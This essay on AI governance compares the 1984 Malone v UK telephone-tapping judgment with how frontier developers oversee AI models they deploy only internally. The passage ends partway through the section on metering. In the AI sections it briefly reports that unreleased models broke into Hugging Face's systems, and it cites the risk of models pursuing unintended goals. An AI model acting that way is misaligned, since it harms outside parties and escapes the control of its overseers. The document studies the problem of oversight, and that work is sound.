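# Malone v United Kingdom and the oversight of AI models used only inside the companies that build them

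## What is being compared?

*Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984) is a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about telephone tapping by the British police. At the time, police in England and Wales tapped telephones under warrants from the Home Secretary, a government minister. Parliament had enacted no overall code setting out when a minister could sign such a warrant or who would check. The Court held that this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. Under Article 8, a state may interfere with these only "in accordance with the law", which requires clear and accessible rules as well as some legal basis. Parliament passed a statute governing interception in 1985.

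Four decades later, a few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also use models internally that they have not released, largely under rules they write themselves. Their position resembles the British one before 1985 in some ways. The most obvious difference is that the overseer is a company rather than a minister.

### The notebook at Malone's trial

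James Malone was an antique dealer who lived in Dorking, Surrey. The police charged him in March 1977 with dishonestly handling stolen goods, and he first stood trial in the summer of 1978. It emerged at the trial that the notebook of the officer in charge of the investigation contained details of one of Malone's telephone conversations. Prosecution counsel then accepted that the details came from an interception under the Home Secretary's warrant.

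Malone believed that the authorities had been opening his post and listening to his calls for years, and he produced bundles of envelopes that had reached him unsealed or stuck down with identical tape. The police had also searched the premises of about twenty people he had recently rung, so he believed they had metered his telephone, meaning that they had recorded the numbers he dialled. The government admitted intercepting one conversation, but denied the metering and denied that interception explained the state of the envelopes. It would not say, in the English courts or in Strasbourg, whether it had intercepted anything else. It conceded that Malone, as a suspected receiver of stolen antiques, belonged to a class of people whose calls it was liable to intercept.

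In September 1978 Malone asked the Post Office, which then ran the telephones, and the police complaints department to remove any listening devices from his line. Both replied that they had no authority to do so. He was acquitted in the criminal case after two juries failed to agree on some of the charges. His civil action against the Metropolitan Police Commissioner failed in the High Court in February 1979, and that July he took his complaint to Strasbourg.

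In the High Court, Sir Robert Megarry held that tapping on Post Office wires broke no law and so needed no authorisation. It could go ahead "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful". This is close to the opposite of a common summary of the case, that tapping was "lawful only by executive warrant", so that summary may mislead. Megarry's view has some historical support, because until 1937 the Post Office tapped lines for the police without a warrant, and ministers then introduced warrants as a matter of policy. But Victorian statutes made it an offence for Post Office staff to disclose or intercept messages improperly, and a 1969 Act gave them a defence if they had obeyed a Secretary of State's warrant. Megarry accepted that the warrant had legal effect to that extent, and the parties were still arguing about these provisions when the case reached Strasbourg.

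The dispute matters for the comparison with AI because a company's safety policy cannot make an unlawful act lawful. The policy can therefore resemble the Home Secretary's warrant only if the warrant was a check the government placed on something it was already free to do.

### Using a model without releasing it

Internal deployment means making an AI model available for use only within the company that developed it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) adapts its definition from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but adds the useful condition that the system must be operational, doing tasks and producing value for the organisation.

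That condition separates internal deployment from training, the process that produces the model. It also helps to separate internal deployment from pre-release testing, in which staff or outside evaluators probe a model for flaws and dangerous abilities. Testers study the model itself, while employees use an internally deployed model to do other work.

A model is released once people outside the company can use it for their own purposes, even if only a few chosen partners have access. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with some safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went on general release with additional safeguards. Neither release counts as internal deployment, although Anthropic's own staff may also use the model.

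In practice the stages overlap. Pistillo notes, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the company put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use during late-stage training. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A model can also stay internal for its whole life. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described debates at both companies about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. It also reports that both companies already have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

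METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, set out the reasoning behind that remark. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, whose main danger is to the buyer. A powerful model can harm outsiders before it is released. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may act on goals its developers never intended. A test that comes after months of internal use is too late to prevent any of these during those months.

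### What the models do, and with what settings

Companies can use internal models in any department, from personnel to legal work. The use that attracts the most attention is AI research, where models write code, run experiments and help to build their successors. Unreleased models have also been used in mathematics. Mills writes that an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other problems.

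The most detailed figures on research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). They cover coding agents, which are model-based programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. By mid-August, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. In May, their total running time was still less than the human staff's working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000.

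People still chose the research priorities and decided which systems to scale up, pause or deploy. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. The agents have kept improving. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites a later OpenAI study which found that by November they were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. However, they failed three quarters of one class of difficult coding tasks.

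OpenAI did not split these numbers between released and unreleased models, and its staff rely heavily on Codex, an agent it also sells. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that use of Codex inside OpenAI was nearly universal. The figures therefore show how much one developer depends on AI to build AI, but not how much of that work its unreleased models do.

A model used inside the company may also behave differently from the version customers use, even when the underlying model is the same. Fable 5, a public version, passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Inside a developer, such barriers may be absent. Kwon and Casper write that "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, are commonly used for research that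 refusals would obstruct. They add that internal systems can have permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code and launching training runs. Some employees can rewrite the standing instructions that shape a system's behaviour.

Looser settings are arguably reasonable, since the company controls the environment and knows who its users are. But Stix and colleagues worried that because safeguards often make a model less capable, a company in a hurry has a reason to run it with fewer of them. In April 2025 they called their account of internal safeguards speculative, because the companies had published so little.

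### Five features to test

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of internal deployment with Malone. Writers on the subject have taken their precedents from industries that handle dangerous things. METR mentioned pathogens and nuclear technology, Kwon and Casper mentioned nuclear inspectors and drug trials, and Stix and colleagues gave most attention to biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. Those precedents concern how to contain a hazard, whereas Malone concerns what kind of rule should govern people who exercise discretion out of sight. The comparison can be tested on five features of the British system.

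1. The practice is consequential and hidden. Tapping gave the police words that the speakers had thought private, and in 1980 the Home Secretary told Parliament that its value depended on secrecy. Internal deployment can affect people far outside the company, yet Kwon and Casper found that regulators cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do. Most of what outsiders know, they know because a company chose to publish it. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's September figures as an unusually granular picture. The two kinds of secrecy differ in their object, however. A tap had a particular target, and the police had to keep that person in the dark for it to work. An AI developer has trade secrets and security to protect, and no single person from whom it must hide the model.

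2. The authority for it does not come from a statutory code. Various Acts touched on interception before 1985, but the European Court of Human Rights recorded that "no overall statutory code" governed it. A developer that gives its staff a new model relies in the main on its ordinary freedom to use what it has made. Legislatures have started to take an interest. California's SB 53, a law of 2025 on frontier AI, obliges large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and Pistillo treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act applies to internal deployment at all.

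3. Rules exist, but they can change without a legislature. The Home Office had settled procedures and had published them. Megarry's complaint was that the government could in law alter them "without warning or subsequent notification". In 1982, for example, the Home Secretary widened the definition of a serious offence by an announcement to Parliament. Frontier developers likewise publish safety frameworks, their own policies on testing and limiting dangerous models, and revise them. After unreleased models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training and raised its safety standards on its own initiative. That change made the rules stricter. A company that can tighten its rules alone can also relax them alone.

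4. The people affected can hardly find out or complain. Malone learned of one call because of a notebook, and the two bodies he approached about his line turned him away. It is harder to say who stands in his place in the case of AI. A business whose systems an internal model has attacked may discover the fact, as Hugging Face did. Members of the public who bear a share of some wider risk have no envelope to hold up as evidence, and METR's objection was that developers who build models in secret impose such risks without the public's knowledge or consent.

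5. The body that authorises is, or is not, separate from the body that benefits. The police asked for a warrant, the senior civil servant at the Home Office examined the request, and the Home Secretary signed. All of them belonged to the machinery of the state and no judge took part, but the investigators who wanted the tap could not approve it themselves. At a frontier developer, one company builds the model, writes the policy on its use, decides whether the policy has been met and gains from the faster research. Stix and colleagues proposed that developers set up two bodies to oversee internal deployment, a board and a dedicated team. Both would sit inside the company.

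## How was telephone tapping authorised before 1985?

The Home Secretary's warrants for telephone tapping developed from the centuries-old government practice of opening private letters. A royal proclamation of 1663 forbade anyone to open letters without a warrant from a Secretary of State. No Act of Parliament expressly gave ministers the power to issue these warrants, but from 1710 the Post Office Acts, which prohibited opening letters in the post, exempted anyone who acted on one.

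Much of the public evidence about the system's early history comes from three Privy Councillors, senior public figures whom the government appointed in 1957 to examine it. They found that the rules were at first looser for telephones than for letters. The Post Office, then a government department, believed that anyone who ran a telephone system could lawfully intercept calls on it. The police and the Security Service (MI5) arranged taps directly with the Post Office's Director-General, without a minister's warrant.

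In 1937 the Home Secretary and the Postmaster General, the minister in charge of the Post Office, reviewed this arrangement. They decided, as a matter of policy, that Post Office staff should not record conversations for the police without a Secretary of State's authority. The Home Office also believed that the old power over letters covered telephone calls. From then on, the Post Office's rule was to tap a line only on an express warrant.

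Before 1937, the Post Office ran the telephone system, relied on a general freedom to use it, and did not need a minister's approval to tap calls. In that respect, its position was closer to that of an AI developer today than it was after 1937.

### The Birkett report and the 1969 Act

The police tapped the telephone of Billy Hill, a suspected gang leader, and came to believe that a barrister named Marrinan was acting improperly with him. The Home Secretary let the barristers' professional bodies see the transcripts, and members of Parliament protested. An inquiry by Privy Councillors, chaired by Lord Birkett, followed in 1957. It concluded that the Home Secretary had made a mistake and that intercepted material should never go outside the public service.

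They were less sure about the law. They heard several theories of where the power to intercept came from, and accepted that they had no authority to choose between them. They favoured the view that the power predated the Post Office Acts, which merely recognised it, and that it covered telephones. They added that Parliament could amend the law if this left too much doubt.

The Home Secretary's discretion to issue warrants was described as "absolute". He could in principle give a warrant to anybody, and during the Second World War the Ministry of Food received warrants for 31 telephone lines. But in practice the Home Office had set its own limits. It first put its conditions for criminal cases in writing in September 1951, in letters to the Metropolitan Police and Customs, after applications had increased.

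The inquiry also found some loose administration. Warrants lasted until someone cancelled them, and a single warrant had occasionally covered several people. In 1947 the Home Office had destroyed its card index of security warrants at the Security Service's suggestion, and the Metropolitan Police had detailed records only from 1953. The Privy Councillors insisted that these gaps had not affected the strict control of interception. For the earlier years they had to rely heavily on what the people who had run the system told them.

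They recommended time limits, monthly reviews, fuller records and a separate warrant for each person. They rejected giving the decision to judges or magistrates, because warrants might become easier to obtain if many people could sign them. One of the three, Patrick Gordon Walker, dissented on the use of tapping against crime and wanted the police to stop it except in rare emergencies. He calculated that interception led to only 0.13 per cent of the Metropolitan Police's arrests for indictable offences, which are broadly the more serious crimes.

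The government carried out the procedural recommendations without legislation. The Home Secretary, R. A. Butler, told the Commons in March 1958 that it had taken the necessary steps, according to Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament. Complaints continued under the new rules. Hansard's *telephone tapping* records a motion that Gordon Walker moved in 1959 about a conversation intercepted without a warrant. The motion also criticised the Home Secretary for failing to keep intercepted material inside the public service.

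While a minister ran the Post Office, the government could instruct it to intercept. The Post Office Act 1969 turned it into a public corporation, so the government needed a legal means of requiring its help. Section 80 allowed the government to demand information about messages "for the like purposes and in the like manner" as before. Schedule 5 gave a defence to staff who obeyed a minister's warrant. Neither provision listed the purposes or described the manner, which left room for a later dispute over how much of the existing practice the Act had made binding.

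People still had to turn to the Birkett report for an account of telephone tapping. Margaret Thatcher, who became Prime Minister in 1979, described the report in a letter as the authoritative statement of policy, practice and procedure. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation has put the letter online.

The government next restated the rules after Malone lost in the High Court. In March 1979 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, promised to study the judgment, but Hansard (1979) also records him telling Parliament that the existing safeguards were adequate. His successor, William Whitelaw, completed the study and on 1 April 1980 published a White Paper, a government policy document, that updated the Birkett rules.

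### One application under the 1980 rules

Suppose that in 1980 detectives in Surrey suspected an antique dealer like Malone of buying stolen goods on a large scale and wanted to tap his telephone. The European Court of Human Rights set out the procedure below, drawing on the White Paper, the Birkett report and the government's evidence.

The detectives could not go straight to the Home Office. Except in great urgency, their chief constable had to support the request, and a senior officer of the Metropolitan Police had to put it forward. The application had to be in writing, give the facts behind it and meet three conditions:

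- The offence was "really serious". This generally meant that a first offender could expect three years in prison, or that a lesser offence involved many people or a likelihood of violence.
- Normal methods of investigation had failed, or were unlikely to succeed.
- There was good reason to think that a tap would lead to an arrest and a conviction.

The dealer would probably have met the first condition. Handling stolen goods carried a maximum sentence of fourteen years, and the government believed that receivers were at the root of much organised crime.

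The application then went to the Permanent Under-Secretary, the most senior civil servant at the Home Office. If he was satisfied, he passed it to the Home Secretary, who decided personally. In an emergency the Home Secretary could agree by telephone and sign the warrant afterwards. Refusals seem to have been uncommon. In 1957 the Privy Councillors expected very few, because the police and Customs filtered their own requests first. But refusals would also be rare if ministers agreed too readily. Until 1957 the Home Office had kept no record of refused applications.

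The warrant gave the dealer's name, address and telephone number. The police would have needed a second warrant to open his post. A small group of Post Office employees recorded his calls, listening only occasionally to check that the machines worked. The tapes went to a special unit of the Metropolitan Police, which wrote down the relevant parts and returned the tapes. Post Office staff then erased them for reuse, usually within a week of the recording. The Surrey detectives received the relevant contents. The unit kept its notes for twelve months, or for as long as the investigation needed them, and then destroyed them.

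The first warrant could last up to two months. After that, only the Home Secretary personally could renew it, for up to a month at a time, and only after the Permanent Under-Secretary had agreed that the original reasons still applied. The Home Secretary and the Metropolitan Police each reviewed every police warrant monthly. The Home Office kept a file with the grounds for the application, the warrant or a note that the application was rejected, and the dates of any renewal and cancellation.

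Nobody told the dealer about the tapping, even after the investigation had ended. The police could use what they heard to find other evidence, but prosecutors did not offer the intercepted material in court, so judges would rarely have had reason to examine a warrant. Malone's trial was an exception because the officer's notebook contained details of an intercepted call.

### What needed no warrant

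This procedure was fairly strict, but it covered only the contents of letters and calls. The Post Office could meter a line for the police without a warrant. Its practice was to do so when the information was essential to an inquiry into serious crime and the police could not get it elsewhere.

Hidden microphones had separate rules. Whitelaw told the Commons in 1980 that their use in investigating serious crime was a matter for chief officers of police (Hansard, 1980). In 1982 MPs complained that they had learned from *The Guardian* of secret police guidelines on bugging and tapping. Whitelaw replied that one MP was confusing surveillance with interception, and promised to publish new guidelines once they were complete (Hansard, 1982).

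The instructions to the police were not always consistent, even for messages that did need a warrant. A 1977 Home Office circular told them that in urgent cases of serious crime the Post Office could let them inspect a telegram if a chief officer telephoned to ask. It did not mention a warrant. The Home Office withdrew this advice in May 1984, while the Strasbourg court was considering Malone's case, and called the passage "in some respects misleading".

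### How many warrants were there?

For most of this period the government would not say how many warrants it issued. The Privy Councillors published figures in 1957 as an exception, and advised against doing so again because hostile intelligence agencies might learn from them. Hansard (1965) records the Home Secretary refusing to tell an MP how many telephone warrants the Metropolitan Police had received in the previous three months. The magazine article State Research's *Telephone tapping [1980]* (1980) pointed out that the 1980 White Paper gave the first official figures in 23 years.

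Home Secretaries authorised 17 telephone interceptions in 1937 and 159 in 1956. Between 1969 and 1979 they generally granted somewhat more than 400 telephone warrants and fewer than 100 postal warrants a year in England and Wales. The number of Home Secretary warrants in force at the end of the year rose from 237 in 1958 to 273 in 1968 and 308 in 1978, an increase of 30 per cent in twenty years. The number of telephones in Britain grew faster, from 7.3 million at the end of 1957 to 26.4 million at the end of 1979, and indictable crime almost quadrupled between 1958 and 1978.

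Whitelaw described the overall increase in warrants as modest, while the Labour MP Ian Mikardo complained that tapping had trebled in twenty years. The figures partly support both claims. Telephone warrants had risen to between two and three times the 1956 level, but letter warrants had fallen, so the combined total had grown more slowly.

Critics mainly suspected that telephones were being tapped without warrants, which a count of warrants could not rule out. In January 1980 an MP asked why the Post Office needed equipment to monitor 1,000 lines at once, according to Hansard (1980). Mikardo argued in a speech recorded in Hansard that the tapping organisation, with a budget of £1.37 million, must employ more than 100 people, far too many for 463 taps a year. This is weak evidence of illegal tapping, because he was guessing both the number of staff and the work each tap involved. He also noted,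 with better support, that the White Paper left out several agencies, including the government's communications headquarters, GCHQ.

### Lord Diplock's review

The government responded to such doubts by appointing Lord Diplock, a judge in the country's highest court, to review the system's purposes, procedures and safeguards continuously and report to the Prime Minister. He had access to the papers and could ask departments for more information. The appointment had no basis in statute, and the terms of reference that Whitelaw read out in 1980 mentioned no power to cancel a warrant or hear a complaint.

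Diplock examined apparently typical cases, selected at random. He found that the applicants had given the Home Secretary accurate and candid information and had sought warrants only in proper cases, that no warrant had run for longer than necessary, and that officials had quickly destroyed irrelevant material. He concluded that the procedures worked satisfactorily and with "the minimum interference with the individual's rights of privacy" (quoted by Whitelaw in Hansard, 1981).

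Diplock's first report came out in March 1981. Whitelaw said that later ones would stay secret, although he would tell Parliament of general findings and of any changes to the arrangements. One Labour MP called the report so complacent that it amounted to a whitewash (Hansard, 1981). John Golding, another Labour MP, trusted Diplock and expected the signed warrants to be in order, but wanted to know whether there were taps that no warrant covered. A sample of warrants could not answer that question. Diplock's findings are good evidence that ministers and officials followed their own rules in the cases he saw, but little evidence about whether anyone avoided the rules altogether.

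### How "serious crime" grew

The government could also change the rules that Diplock was checking. The Home Office's 1951 definition of serious crime covered offences likely to bring a first offender three years in prison, and lesser offences involving many people. The White Paper added lesser offences where there was good reason to fear violence.

In January 1982 Whitelaw assured an MP that Parliament would be informed of any changes (Hansard, 1982). That April he announced that, on Diplock's recommendation, the definition of "serious" would now include offences with very large financial rewards, even if a first conviction would not necessarily bring three years in prison. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined Malone's complaint before the Court did, noted that the government had enlarged the definition twice since the 1969 Act "without recourse to Parliament".

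Neither change looks unreasonable in itself, and the Home Office had used the same freedom to narrow its practice. It stopped intercepting letters about illegal lotteries in 1953, partly because public attitudes had changed, and soon afterwards it stopped opening mail to look for obscene material. But Parliament had no vote on any of these decisions, and Whitelaw had promised only to inform it.

### Why the government refused a statute

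Whitelaw's main reasons in 1980 for leaving the rules out of legislation were that interception worked only if it was secret and that ministers already answered to Parliament for how they used it.

Whitelaw developed the argument about secrecy a year later, when MPs tried to put the White Paper's conditions into the bill that created British Telecommunications. Their proposal would have made tapping without a warrant an offence punishable by up to three years in prison. Whitelaw told the House that "secrecy and litigation cannot be reconciled". His legal advice was that anyone who suspected a tap could sue the Home Secretary for breaking the statutory conditions. He said the court would need the information behind the warrant to decide the case fairly, and some of it came from informants whose lives might be at risk. If he withheld that information, he would lose the case.

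MPs from both main parties challenged this. The Conservative John Gorst pointed out that a person could already go to court over a suspected tap. Malone had done so, and the government had still avoided disclosing whether it had tapped his line. However, that case was about whether tapping under a warrant was legal at all, so the judge did not need to assess the reasons for a particular warrant. If a statute had set conditions for warrants, those reasons would have mattered, so Whitelaw's worry was legitimate.

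A statute need not have had the same effect. Golding suggested amending the proposal so that nobody could bring such a case. Whitelaw himself mentioned that West German law regulated surveillance by statute while excluding the ordinary courts. He thought such an exclusion would be extraordinary in Britain, but that objection applies to only one form of legislation and does not show that written rules are incompatible with secrecy.

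The argument that ministers were accountable to Parliament was weaker. A minister who answers to the Commons is some check on abuse, and Whitelaw could fairly say that magistrates or judges would not be accountable in that way. But he told MPs in December 1982 that he would answer questions only on general issues about the arrangements and on the judicial monitor's role (Hansard, 1982), so the Commons could hardly judge how well he chose his targets. Tony Benn had asked in 1980 for legislation covering only the principles, not operational details, and Whitelaw had refused.

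The Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure, an official inquiry into police powers and prosecutions, disagreed with the government in January 1981. Although it had no evidence that existing controls failed to prevent abuse, it recommended a statute for police surveillance, including telephone tapping, because written law would make the rules clearer and open them to public and parliamentary scrutiny. This argument is stronger than one that depends on proving misconduct, since outsiders had little chance of finding any.

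The government did not adopt the recommendation, and it defeated the attempt to amend the telecommunications bill. In January 1983 Whitelaw still relied on that vote, which he called an endorsement by a substantial majority (Hansard, 1983). In March 1984, by then in the House of Lords, he committed the government to legislating (Hansard, 1984). This was a month after the Strasbourg hearing and before the judgment.

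## What did the English and European courts find wrong with it?

Two courts ruled on Malone's complaint and reached opposite results because they answered different questions. In 1979 Megarry considered whether telephone tapping broke English law, and in 1984 the European Court of Human Rights considered whether English law controlled tapping clearly enough to satisfy Article 8.

Malone asked Megarry to declare that tapping his line without his consent was unlawful, even under the Home Secretary's warrant. The official law report, ICLR's *Malone v Metropolitan Police Comr (No 2)*, lists property, privacy, confidentiality and human rights as the grounds of his claim. Megarry considered only tapping in which Post Office staff recorded calls from wires inside their own system. He said he was not concerned with hidden transmitters, or with devices that could be installed only by entering someone's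 premises.

### Why Megarry held that tapping was lawful

Megarry considered each legal wrong that tapping might amount to and rejected them all. He began with property, holding that nobody owns the words that travel along a telephone line, copyright aside, so a recording took nothing that belonged to Malone.

Megarry then considered trespass, which had supplied the best-known English limit on ministers' warrants. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), officials acting on a Secretary of State's warrant had entered John Entick's house and taken his papers, and the court held that the warrant did not protect them. Endicott, in *Was Entick v Carrington a Landmark?*, stresses that the officials lost because these acts were trespasses for which the law gave them no defence. Post Office staff who made recordings on Post Office premises did not trespass on anyone's land, so they needed no such defence.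 The judge in Entick's case had remarked that "the eye cannot by the laws of England be guilty of a trespass", and Megarry in effect took the same view of listening.

He found that English law contained no general right to privacy, and no narrower right to hold a telephone conversation at home without interference. According to extracts from his judgment in the case summary *Malone v Commissioner of the Police for the Metropolis (No 2)*, he was willing to recognise a right for the first time if existing principles pointed firmly to it, but thought that only Parliament should create "an altogether new right". He also found that the Post Office owed its subscribers no duty of confidence, and that a person who overheard a call, whether by tapping or by accident, owed none either.

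Malone also argued that tapping telephones must be unlawful because no statute or rule of common law had given anyone the power to do it. Megarry replied that an act which breaks no law needs no such power.

This reply put the government in the same position as a private person, who is free to do whatever the law does not forbid. The legal commentator Green (2023) calls this the "hidden and ugly implication" of a principle that sounds liberal, because it lets the state do as it likes to people until a law forbids it.

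Lawyers still disagree about whether the principle should apply to the state. In a later case about a council that had banned hunting on its land, Mr Justice Laws held that a public body needs a positive legal justification for everything it does, while private persons (companies presumably among them) need none. Endicott rejects this, arguing that English governments have always had open-ended powers to act for the public good and that nobody could usefully list them all in advance. In his view, the rule of law is safe as long as the government obeys the law, Parliament can take its powers away and the courts can restrain abuse.

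Malone's case is awkward for this view. Endicott accepts that open-ended powers call for "active, creative judges", but Megarry did not believe a judge could create what was missing here. Parliament could have created it but had not.

### Why he said that tapping "cries out for legislation"

Megarry had no power to enforce Article 8, because the European Convention was not part of English law. Malone therefore asked him to use it as a guide where English law was uncertain, and cited *Klass and Others*, a September 1978 judgment in which the Strasbourg court upheld West Germany's surveillance law. Megarry compared the German safeguards with those in the Birkett report. He found that none of the German safeguards existed in England as established law, and only a few had equivalents in administrative practice. He could not see how English law satisfied the Convention, and said that this was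 not a subject "on which it is possible to feel any pride".

Megarry still thought that a court was the wrong body to fix the problem. A judge might have been able to declare all tapping unlawful, but Megarry accepted that the police should be able to tap in proper cases. The law had to settle when they could do so and on what conditions. That would require new offices with defined duties, which judges cannot set up, so he said that the subject "cries out for legislation".

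He also wrote that the legislation should protect suspects in particular, because a reasonable suspicion may turn out to be wrong. Independent safeguards would prevent some cases of excessive zeal and give some reassurance to people who, like Malone, believed that the police were persecuting them.

Megarry limited his decision to taps that the Post Office carried out on its own premises, under the Home Secretary's warrant, when the police had good reason to ask and used the material only against crime. He expressly decided nothing about taps for other purposes or by other people. His statement that tapping was lawful without a warrant was therefore a step in his reasoning, and he never had to apply it to a tap that had no warrant.

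One of his criticisms, that nobody could enforce the administrative rules in court, later proved a little too strong. *Regina v. Secretary of State for the Home Department, Ex parte Ruddock* (Weekly Law Reports, 1987) concerns John Cox, a vice-president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and a member of the Communist Party. Catherine Massiter, a former MI5 officer, swore that she had applied in 1983 for a warrant to tap his telephone, and that MI5 had no evidence against him of the kind the published criteria required. Mr Justice Taylor held in 1986 that Cox could legitimately expect the Home Secretary to follow those criteria, because governments had published them repeatedly and applied them regularly. Cox still lost, because he could not show that the Home Secretary had decided irrationally or that anyone had used the material for party politics.

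The case also counts against Whitelaw's claim that secrecy and litigation were irreconcilable, because Taylor heard it even though the government refused to confirm or deny that it had tapped Cox. But an expectation that ministers will follow their policy probably gives little protection if they change the policy first. Parliament had also passed its interception statute before Taylor ruled.

### What "in accordance with the law" requires

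The European Commission of Human Rights found a breach of Article 8 in December 1982, by eleven votes to none, with one abstention. Eighteen judges of the European Court of Human Rights heard argument in February 1984 and gave judgment on 2 August. They considered only tapping for the police in criminal investigations, not tapping for Customs or MI5.

The government refused to say how much it had intercepted, but the Court did not need to know whether anyone had listened to Malone's other calls. It held that the mere existence of a system of secret surveillance interferes with the rights of anyone whose calls the police are liable to tap.

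The government then had to show that the interference was "in accordance with the law". The Court took its test from two earlier judgments, about a newspaper and about prisoners' letters:

- The interference must have some basis in domestic law, which may be unwritten.
- The law must be accessible, so that people can get an adequate idea of the rules that apply.
- The law must be foreseeable. People must be able to work out the consequences of an action to a reasonable degree, with advice if they need it.

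Everyone agreed that tapping under a warrant was lawful in England. The government argued that in cases of secret surveillance this was what mattered most. It said that requiring foreseeability made sense for laws that restrict what people may do, but the rules on tapping did not require the public to do anything.

The Court accepted part of this. It agreed that the law does not have to let a suspect predict when the police will listen, because he could then change his behaviour accordingly. But it held that the law must give the public an adequate indication of the circumstances and conditions under which the authorities may tap phones.

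The Court reasoned that neither the people affected nor the general public can examine how officials use a secret power, so "the risks of arbitrariness are evident". It concluded that the law could not give ministers unlimited discretion over such a power. The law had to indicate the scope of their discretion, and how they were to use it, clearly enough to protect people against arbitrary interference.

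The Court repeated an earlier ruling that the law itself need not contain all the detailed procedures and conditions. Under this standard, a government could still leave much of the detail to administrative rules, provided that the law set the limits.

### Two readings of section 80

The government claimed that English law already did this, through the phrase "for the like purposes and in the like manner" in section 80 of the Post Office Act 1969.

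The government read these words as having turned the practice of 1968 into law. On that reading, the police could obtain a tap only to detect crime, and only under a warrant signed personally by the Home Secretary. The warrant had to carry a time limit and give the name, address and telephone number. Ministers could not widen the purposes of tapping or change the method without a new Act.

The Commission saw several problems with this, and Malone adopted its reasoning:

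- The section referred to requirements that "may be laid" on the minister in charge of the Post Office. That could mean any requirement the government might lawfully have imposed in 1969, when the law set no clear limits, and not only those it actually imposed.
- Even if the section did refer to actual practice, nobody could tell which parts of the practice had become law. The government had widened its definition of serious crime twice since 1969 without asking Parliament.
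- Megarry had read the section differently. He accepted that it referred to the existing arrangements, but still regarded them as purely administrative.
- The government's own White Paper of 1980 did not mention section 80 as a source of the rules.

Whitelaw's refusal to legislate in 1980 was particularly hard to reconcile with the government's case. If section 80 had made the main conditions legally binding, he was resisting something Parliament had done eleven years earlier.

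The Court declined to choose between the readings, because interpreting English statutes was a matter for the English courts. It only had to decide whether the law was reasonably clear, and the dispute was strong evidence that it was not. The Court described the law as "somewhat obscure and open to differing interpretations". It could not say with reasonable certainty which parts of the power rested on legal rules and which depended on the government's discretion. All eighteen judges, including the British judge, Sir Vincent Evans, found a breach of Article 8.

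The European Court found a breach while accepting much of what the government had told it about the system. Detailed procedures existed, and the public could read about them in the Birkett report, the White Paper and ministers' statements. The Court even said the statistics showed that the procedures were effective in keeping the number of warrants relatively low, given the growth in crime and in telephones. Leon Brittan, who had succeeded Whitelaw as Home Secretary, repeated these points to Parliament that October before acknowledging that the law had not been clear enough (Hansard, 1984). A careful and well-publicised system of tapping could therefore still breach Article 8 if the law did not bind the people who ran it.

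### Was tapping "lawful only by executive warrant"?

The British government argued at Strasbourg that tapping was lawful only with an executive warrant. This is a common summary of the case, but Megarry had rejected the argument and the European Court did not adopt it.

| Account | Did the law require a warrant? | What limited the Home Secretary? |
|---|---|---|
| The government at Strasbourg | Yes, since the 1969 Act | The main conditions of 1968, which only a new Act could change |
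| Megarry | No, because nothing made tapping unlawful | Administrative rules, which the government could change at any time |
| European Court of Human Rights | The Court did not decide | The law was too unclear to say, and this was the breach |

The government had not always taken this position. In the High Court the Solicitor General, who appeared for the Home Secretary, argued that a warrant "was not needed to make the tapping lawful", and Megarry agreed. Five weeks after that judgment the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, told the Commons that a warrant was needed to make tapping lawful.

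Hansard (1979) records the exchange, after midnight on 2 April. The Labour MP Alexander Lyon said that, under Megarry's ruling, the police and the security services did not have to ask for a warrant. Rees answered that any Post Office official who tapped a line without one would commit a crime. Lyon asked how it could be a crime if nothing prohibited tapping. Rees said only that the authority had to come from him, that he was confident it was a criminal offence, and that he would be happy to discuss the matter.

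Rees may have been right about Post Office staff. The Telegraph Act 1868 made it an offence for them to intercept a message "contrary to his duty", and an employee who ignored the 1937 rule on warrants could well have been acting contrary to duty. The government relied on this offence at Strasbourg, and the Commission thought that the offence and section 80 together probably did make a warrant compulsory, which gives the common summary some support. But the employee's duty came at least partly from a policy ministers had adopted without legislation. If they could also change it without legislation, the criminal law gave little protection against ministers.

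Later English authority is closer to Megarry's view. In a ruling collected by GUARDINT, a research project on the oversight of intelligence agencies, a tribunal treated *Malone* as having settled that telephone interception was not unlawful at common law. The tribunal added that authorisation was not required until the Act of 1985.

The summary accurately describes official practice after 1937, but as a statement of law it obscures the fault the European Court found. If English law had clearly required the police to get a warrant before tapping a phone, and had set out when a minister could grant one, the government would have had a good answer to the point on which it lost.

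### The ruling on metering

The Court ruled separately on metering. The Post Office's metering device recorded the number dialled and the time and length of each call. The Post Office had designed it for its own purposes, such as checking bills and investigating complaints about the service.

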